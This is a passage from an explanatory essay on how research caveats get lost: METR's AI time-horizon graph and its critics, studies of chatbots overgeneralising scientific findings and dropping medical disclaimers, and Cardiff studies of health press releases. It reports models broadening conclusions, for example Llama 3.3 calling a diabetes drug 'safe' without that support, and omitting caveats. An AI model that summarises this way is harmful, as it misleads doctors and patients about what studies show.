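### From timed humans to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR made the graph.

1. METR timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
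2. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded how often it succeeded.
3. For each model, METR fitted a curve of success against human time and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6.

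| Time the task takes a human | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

This model has a four-hour horizon but fails 30% of one-hour tasks. An employer who wanted an 80% success rate would have to limit it to tasks that take a person about 24 minutes. But it would complete 20% of the tasks that take a person a working week.

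A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on four-hour tasks may consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The limits METR published

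Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If METR had chosen tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the rate of growth would hardly change. The horizons in their paper range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly 12 doublings. If o3's horizon were wrong by a factor of two, that would add or remove one doubling and change the doubling time by less than a tenth.

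METR also acknowledged that its tasks were tidier than most real work, and that models did worse on messier ones. In a small experiment with METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore save an experienced maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes.

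Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, returned to these limits in a note METR published in January 2026. Kwa still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision or drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. Kwa's first point was that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace at a 50 per cent success rate, not how long the AI can work independently. An AI that solves a task usually finishes much faster than a person would.

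The second was precision. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. "We mean those error bars," Kwa wrote, adding that the true figure could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half. It made little sense to care whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

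Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR had measured mostly software and research tasks. When it applied the method to other kinds of task, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would become three to seven minutes. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

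Some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The invented model above would have a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds if its curve held that far, but METR cannot check such a figure. Kwa estimated that checking one would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, nearly all of them free of errors.

### How the limits went missing

METR itself made the first omission. The text of its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), warned that it was unclear how the rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact, and that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. But the title did not mention software. The conference version of the paper, from October 2025, added the word. The heading of the 1980 opioid letter similarly did not mention hospitals.

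After that, people often shared the graph alone. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), describes screenshots that researchers, engineers and businesspeople had "posted and reposted to death on X". In the paper, the caption under the graph explains that human professionals set the task lengths and that the success rate is 50 per cent. Cropping the picture can remove both limits without any rewording. Compression explains this well, because a screenshot has little room for a list of limits.

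That explanation fits an essay less well. In January 2026 Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published *2026: This is AGI*. The essay extended METR's trend to forecast that AI agents would reliably complete tasks that take human experts a full day by 2028 and a full century by 2037. The forecast still measures tasks by human time, but it replaces the stated success rate with "reliably" and widens software tasks to tasks in general. A century of full-time work is about 200,000 hours, while METR's longest task took 30 hours. Sequoia had a financial interest in optimism about AI, but that alone does not show why the essay left the limits out.

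Kwa pointed out that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI forecast to have a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way. Small changes in assumptions also have large effects on forecasts that extrapolate this far. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single setting, on which there is little data, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

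The name "time horizon" probably encourages the first mistake on Kwa's list. "A four-hour time horizon" sounds as if the model can work for four hours, and the phrase doesn't indicate that the hours refer to how long a task takes a human. People who read it this way misjudge AI's speed as well as its ability, since a model may finish a four-hour task in a fraction of that time.

Coast FM's February news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) made clear that METR assesses models' ability to develop software, but described the trend as AI "getting twice as good" about every seven months. Kwa had warned against a similar inference, that a model with twice the horizon automates twice as much work. It does not, because it may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

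Academic authors can also leave out limits when they mention a finding in passing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors by AI agents, accurately describes METR's measure as human-equivalent task duration at 50 per cent completion. In the same sentence, it states that this horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, without limiting the claim to software or mentioning the margin of error.

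In February 2026 Grace Huckins wrote about these misunderstandings in *MIT Technology Review*. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that "people are reading too much into the graph", and Kwa predicted that the caveats would be stripped out as the results spread. The journalist Derek Thompson also spoke to METR employees and wrote a list of myths about the graph. The graph was free to view, but only paying subscribers could read Thompson's full analysis.

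### Answers, a correction and a warning label

On 6 February 2026, METR published a page for its latest measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page has a graph followed by questions and answers. METR's answer to the first question, whether a time horizon is how long an AI agent can act autonomously, begins with "No." In other answers, METR explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

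The page also explains that it is a mistake to count solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks that can't easily be divided, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

On 3 March METR corrected an error in its calculations. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every model's success appear to fall more gradually with task length than it did. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR recorded the change in the page's list of updates. Screenshots already in circulation still showed the old figures.

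Later that month Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a post for METR and looked for others like it. Barry estimated how much various choices affected the 50 per cent horizons of recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect on the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite happens to include | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves |
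| Leaving out tasks that anyone can find online | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

In one of Barry's tests, improving a model's results shortened its measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, although it sometimes failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, that horizon fell to 9 hours. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed the 50 per cent line later. The 80 per cent horizon rose as expected, almost doubling to over two hours.

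The suite was also running out of hard tasks. By then it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the times humans would need for many of the longest tasks were guesses.

When METR added its result for Claude Mythos Preview to the graph's page on 8 May, it also added a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." This may be METR's best-designed caveat, because it gives a number, applies to particular points on the graph, and is short enough to fit in a screenshot. People see the answers further down the page only if they visit it and keep reading.

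### Criticism of the graph itself

Some critics think the graph would mislead even careful readers. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. A small step in score might be a huge step in ability, or the reverse. Measuring tasks in human time, as METR does, does not necessarily solve this problem. Four hours is twice as long as two, but a task that takes a person twice as long need not be twice as hard for an AI.

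Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the relationship between human time and difficulty, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

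Their estimates predicted success on tasks they had held back better than their baseline, a version of METR's method that METR had found more accurate than the original. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. Their estimates for the strongest models hardly differed from METR's, so the results give little support to the idea that recent progress is an illusion.

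Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth either. They calculated a score for each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the pair's own horizon estimates were. The graph may therefore be a good measure of the models' ability on METR's tasks, but a less accurate measure of how much human working time that ability represents.

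*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from 29 November, examined the human times instead. METR's formula treats these times as exact, although METR often timed only a few people on a task and ignored failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler varied these assumptions, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. Individual horizons were much less stable. Every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people normally differ from one another.

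Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. Barry's corrections mostly lowered the horizons. Because these adjustments work in opposite directions, critics cannot conclude that METR's horizons are far too long just by adding up the flaws.

The doubling time itself could be biased. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which would make the newest models' horizons too short as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Kwa had mentioned a related problem in January. Most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take people could distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

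Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, an extrapolation of METR's results gave the best models of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). For the comparison, Naam converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

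Much of this criticism applies to uses that METR had already warned against. METR states on its page that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and Naam credits it with understanding the problem. A more serious finding concerns the rate of growth, which METR has always been most confident about. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted, although four months at one company is a short record. Kwa and colleagues had found little sign of slower growth on somewhat more realistic tasks but could not rule it out for the full range of a software engineer's work. ErnestScribbler's analysis cannot rebut Naam on this point because it tests the trend's robustness only on METR's tasks.

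Readers who dismissed the trend because of the limits would also have been wrong. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, already more than the long-run trend implied. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the caveat that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so even someone who shares only the full title passes it on. An appendix contains diagnostics for the time horizons.

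*MIT Technology Review* covered the update the same day, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises its article. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Computers can check answers in coding or mathematics, which makes it easier to train models on those subjects, but they cannot check whether a research idea is good.

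Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about rapid AI progress, called the more creative tests a welcome change. Matt Putz of METR expected that it would remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check.

This coverage kept more of the limits than the February story did. According to the summary, the article explained that task difficulty was measured by how long the tasks took humans, said that people had often misinterpreted the original graph, and focused on the gap between checkable work and judgement. But the summary gives neither the 50 per cent success rate nor any margin of error. It also says that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, when the 2025 paper's main estimate was seven. Newsroom America based its summary on two shorter summaries of the article, so the magazine may not be responsible for the omissions or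 the error.

Faisal (2026) reported on the update two days later for the technology site Paktechstan, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The full headline includes the new limit, adding that AI "still fails the judgment test", but leaves out the old ones, since it mentions neither software nor a success rate. The new limit also became stronger as it spread. The page's short description says that no model "cleared the bar" on work requiring judgement, but in Newsroom America's account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

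So Kwa's prediction was only partly right. Journalists passed on the caveat about judgement, perhaps because it was news. The success rate was an old detail of the method and easier to leave out. But the success rate greatly affects what "a week's worth of human work" means. If the figure is a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, and the curve is as shallow as the one in the invented example, the model would succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take a person about four hours.

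## AI-written summaries and medical disclaimers

People increasingly ask a chatbot to summarise a study instead of reading it, so which of its limitations they see depends on what the chatbot includes. A researcher who cited Nunnally for the 0.70 standard may never have opened the book, but a model asked to summarise an abstract is given the whole abstract. Lack of access to the text therefore cannot explain why a summary omits one of the abstract's caveats.

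Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models broaden a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from leading general science journals.

### What counted as an overgeneralisation

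Peters and Chin-Yee coded a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of three features.

- It describes a whole category without any number or quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of describing the people in the study.
- It reports a result in the present tense. The authors of one abstract wrote that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT turned this into "does not significantly increase".
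- It recommends an action, for example that doctors should prescribe a therapy, where a narrower conclusion would only report that patients had benefited from it.

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had a broad conclusion and the original did not. Two people coded the texts. A third, who did not know which were AI-written, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table compares the original abstract's conclusion with the one Meta's Llama 3.3 produced.

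| | Original abstract | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Compared with | Placebo | Missing |
| Effect on body mass index | None | Missing |
| Verdict | "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar | "is an effective and safe treatment option" |

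A doctor who read only Llama's conclusion would not learn that the result covered only half a year, which matters because a teenager may have the disease for life. The need to be brief is a poor explanation for this omission, because "through 26 weeks" is three words. Llama's conclusion also adds the word "safe", although the original conclusion does not mention safety.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are less serious. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A reader who wants to know whether coffee is safe may prefer the present tense, and scientists often use it too. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from replacing medical journals' cautious style with the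 usual style of other sciences. The change with the most obvious consequences, from description to advice, was rare. Among the four older models, it occurred in no more than 5 per cent of summaries.

### Model age, prompts and temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three requests. One simply asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and the third added "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how many more of the 100 medical conclusions were broad in the summaries than in the originals. For example, after the simple request, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had a broad conclusion, 45 more than the 20 originals that did.

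| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 31 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The study's best-known result, taken from this table, is that ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. DeepSeek had the lowest rate, after a simple request, and Llama 3.3 had the highest, when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

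Newer models generally did worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 the main exception. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Peters and Chin-Yee ran several older models through an API with fixed settings and most newer ones through public websites with unknown settings. But they ran both versions of Llama through the API, and the newer one was more than twice as bad.

"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" recommends Claude for summarising science because its summaries' conclusions were not significantly broader than the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, and a p-value of 0.064 does not show that there was no difference.

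Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model that received all three requests except Claude, and overall it nearly doubled the odds of one. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that they have not tested the idea. A simpler possible explanation is that a broad conclusion can also be accurate. It may well be true that dulaglutide helps young people with diabetes, so a request to avoid inaccuracies does not clearly forbid saying so. A request to name the patients, dose and duration would be more direct, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not try one. They do suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense.

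Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made a larger difference. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries had broad conclusions at 0.7, about a fifth would have them at 0. Many chatbot websites do not let users change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because people who rate answers for RLHF may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. That would be a form of incentive, although the model itself gains nothing. RLHF does not always have this effect, since InstructGPT, which was also trained with it, hedged too much. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up survey of laypeople, scientists and models, also raises the possibility that models overuse sweeping statements because they overrate the credibility of such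 statements.

Summaries can also lose caveats if a model has access only to abstracts, for instance because the full articles are behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section. Even a faithful summary of the abstract would therefore be more confident than the discussion section. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and Thelwall did not check the ratings against human judgement, because the aim was to find out how a model would read the articles.

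### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also collected expert-written summaries of the 100 full articles, all clinical studies, from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI-written summaries as in the experts' summaries (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

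Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30 per cent of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68 per cent of the AI-written ones did, a little over twice as many. The experts were writing for other experts, and human-written press releases might compare less well with the AI summaries.

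News coverage of the study left out some of its limits. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold difference to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and to all 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts used only 600 summaries, none of them by Llama. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. Peters, who worked at the university, and Chin-Yee had measured whether a conclusion was broader than its source, not whether it was wrong. The 73 per cent figure came from one model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts, using one prompt.

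### Hedging in machine-learning abstracts

Researchers also use AI to write and edit their own papers, and it could remove a caveat before anyone else reads them. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, looked for signs of this in 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. They divided the papers at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and counted words in the abstracts.

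Hedging words such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "prove", "show" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedging word in every three abstracts to one in every four.

Jang and colleagues argue that if researchers had simply become bolder, assertive words should have increased as hedges declined. They would expect AI editing that removes caution without adding confidence to reduce hedges alone. Stock phrases also became much more common. "Existing methods often", for example, appeared about ten times as often as before, after adjusting for the larger number of papers.

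This is consistent with AI-assisted writing but does not prove it, because Jang and colleagues sorted the papers by date, not by whether the authors had used AI. The papers' topics also changed over the same years, and the selection of papers may have changed too. The number from one conference, ICLR, fell from 3,783 in 2023 to 2,258 in 2024. Hedging may also have been declining before ChatGPT existed. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found a decline between 1997 and 2021.

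The size of the decline also makes it seem unlikely that AI caused all of it. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had substantially modified about 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied here and the other abstracts still had 1.88 hedging words per 1,000, the AI-modified ones would need to contain no hedging words at all to bring the average down to 1.45. This calculation may understate AI's effect, because machine-learning researchers may use AI more than other computer scientists, and light editing could remove a "might" without counting as substantial. A better test would be to check whether the abstracts with the new stock phrases also have fewer hedges.

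Even a proven link would not show how many caveats authors had lost, because an abstract full of hedges can still fail to mention that the method works on only one dataset.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

When people ask a chatbot about their health, the relevant caveat is often that the chatbot is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models included this disclaimer.

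The researchers asked 17 language models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches. They also gave 14 models and model versions that can interpret images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They submitted each question and image three times. The table gives the results for the written questions.

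| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o; Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet; Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro; Grok 2; DeepSeek V2.5, V3 and R1 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

The years refer to when companies released the models; Sharma and colleagues ran every test between February and April 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimers were concentrated in a few subjects. It included one in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions, where the rate could hardly fall further.

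Disclaimer rates varied by company as well as by year. Among the models released in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2 per cent of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses to medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent for models released in 2023 to 1.05 per cent for those released in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit the results for individual models in their preprint. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included a disclaimer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included one only for 3.1 per cent of skin images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash included one for 26.9 per cent of mammograms, 68.8 per cent of X-rays and 26.0 per cent of skin images. A simple average across the four models is about 10 per cent, roughly half the 2023 rate.

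### Whether the missing disclaimers matter

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and got nearly the opposite result. In July 2025 they put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent recommended seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1 per cent contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer.

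Grok 3 appears in both studies. It never included a disclaimer in the first, but in the second it unconditionally advised the patient to see a doctor in 89 per cent of its answers. The questions differed, since Reis and colleagues chose people with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom a referral is the obvious advice. Still, the models' answers evidently continued to urge caution, even though most no longer described the models' limits.

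One defence of this change is that models have become more accurate, although even an accurate chatbot is not a doctor. Sharma and colleagues found that image models with more accurate diagnoses included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This does not show that developers removed the warnings because the answers had improved, since newer models may simply be both more accurate and less likely to include a disclaimer.

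*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the defence. In November 2025 the researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on low back pain. In the written answers, 88.4 per cent of the recommendations were accurate, and 82.8 per cent of the answers had a disclaimer, which here included advice to consult a doctor. The models interpreted scans poorly, yet only 28 per cent of those answers had a disclaimer. Warnings were therefore less common where patients needed them more, though the researchers used only five image cases and chose them to be difficult.

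It is unclear whether any company made this change deliberately. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design changes had caused the decline, because developers do not publish how these safety features work. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, as saying that dropping disclaimers is "increasing the usage". Higher usage is a plausible incentive, but the quote is not evidence of any company's reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI on medical questions. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

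Another defence is that people ignore stock disclaimers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot conversations and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in other ways, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the disclaimer. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) randomly added a disclaimer to voice assistants' answers. According to Reis and colleagues, people who heard it were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. But the disclaimer told people not to act before talking to a physician, which is closer to the referrals that Sharma and colleagues excluded than to "I am an AI".

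A disclaimer is also less useful if it appears equally often on good and bad answers, because users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

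The fall in disclaimers looks more dramatic in the figures than the loss of scope conditions, but a reader can more easily make up for a missing disclaimer than for a missing dose or duration. Nobody can work out from general knowledge that a trial lasted 26 weeks, but "I am not a doctor" applies to every question, so a user can learn it once. A company can also display it permanently beside the chat. Sharma and colleagues would have missed such a notice because they tested models through programming interfaces.

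### Tests of newer models

Neither Peters and Chin-Yee's study nor Sharma and colleagues' appears to have a published replication on models released in 2026. Their rates come from models that companies have since replaced, and current models could be better or worse.

Related tests suggest that greater accuracy will not necessarily solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' appraisals of cancer research papers with those of experts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers, but they left out information that the experts had included, which an audit for false statements alone would not have detected. The larger models tended to omit more than the smaller ones.

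In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, to describe numerical predictions by choosing from fixed lists of phrases such as "very likely" and "highly uncertain". The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but their choices often did not match the numbers, especially when describing uncertainty. Supplying the exact statistics did not fix this. Six of the nine were small models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so the overall result is a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

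## Health press releases and the news written from them

Press officers summarised research long before chatbots did. When a university or journal announces a medical study, its press office usually sends journalists a release, and many write their stories from it without checking the paper closely. A caveat therefore has to be kept twice, first by the press officer and then by the journalist. Psychologists and journalism researchers at Cardiff University compared papers, releases and stories, and later ran a randomised trial to test whether caveats added to releases would appear in the news.

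### How the Cardiff group coded each text

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Many of the papers reported correlational studies, in which researchers observe people without assigning them to a treatment. Such a study may find that coffee drinkers have more headaches, but it usually cannot show that coffee causes them, since coffee drinkers may also sleep less.

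The coders graded the main claim in each text on a seven-point scale. "Coffee is associated with headaches" would rank below "coffee might cause headaches", and "coffee causes headaches" would rank highest. In releases and stories they graded the headline and first two sentences, where writers normally put the main claim. In papers they took the strongest claim in the abstract or discussion. A release counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the paper's, so the method missed any exaggeration already in the paper. Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours.

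A third of the releases on correlational studies made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. News stories exaggerated 81 per cent of the time when the release did, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. Sumner and colleagues held the scientists mostly responsible, because scientists normally approve their university's releases.

### Caveats in releases and in news

The 2011 university releases contained too few caveats to analyse properly. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, therefore added 534 releases from journals such as the *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. They looked for caveats such as a warning that vitamin D might not itself prevent bowel cancer, because people with high levels of it may just be healthier.

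Only 15 per cent of the releases that gave explicit advice included a caveat about it, and 14 per cent of the releases on correlational research included a caveat about cause. But journalists often used the caveats they were given. When a release qualified its advice, 47 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 8.5 per cent when it did not. The odds of a caveat were 9.5 times higher, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 32, although only 14 of the releases with such a caveat got any coverage. For caveats about cause, the shares were 46 and 10 per cent. The results section gives an odds ratio of 7.6 for these, which matches the percentages, but the abstract gives 9.5.

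These figures do not show how many caveats press officers removed, because the coders looked for caveats in releases and stories but not in the papers. Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, checked all three texts for the source of the study's funding. It appeared in 94 per cent of the papers, 29 per cent of the releases and 9 per cent of the stories, a fall of about 70 per cent at each step. Readers can use a funding statement to judge how far to trust a result, although it isn't a caveat.

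### The randomised trial

Releases with caveats may differ from other releases in many ways, so comparing them cannot show whether caveats in a release cause caveats in the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested whether they do in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), using 312 releases from nine British press offices. The offices sent in each release shortly before issuing it, and the researchers used a random number to decide which changes to suggest.

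One change matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for correlational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause, such as "this was an observational study, which does not allow us to conclude" that wine had caused the extra cancers. Some releases were assigned both changes. The control group got a harmless wording change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Two coders who did not know each release's group examined the 2,257 news items that followed.

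The table's middle column compares releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the press office followed the suggestion. The right-hand column compares them by their published wording.

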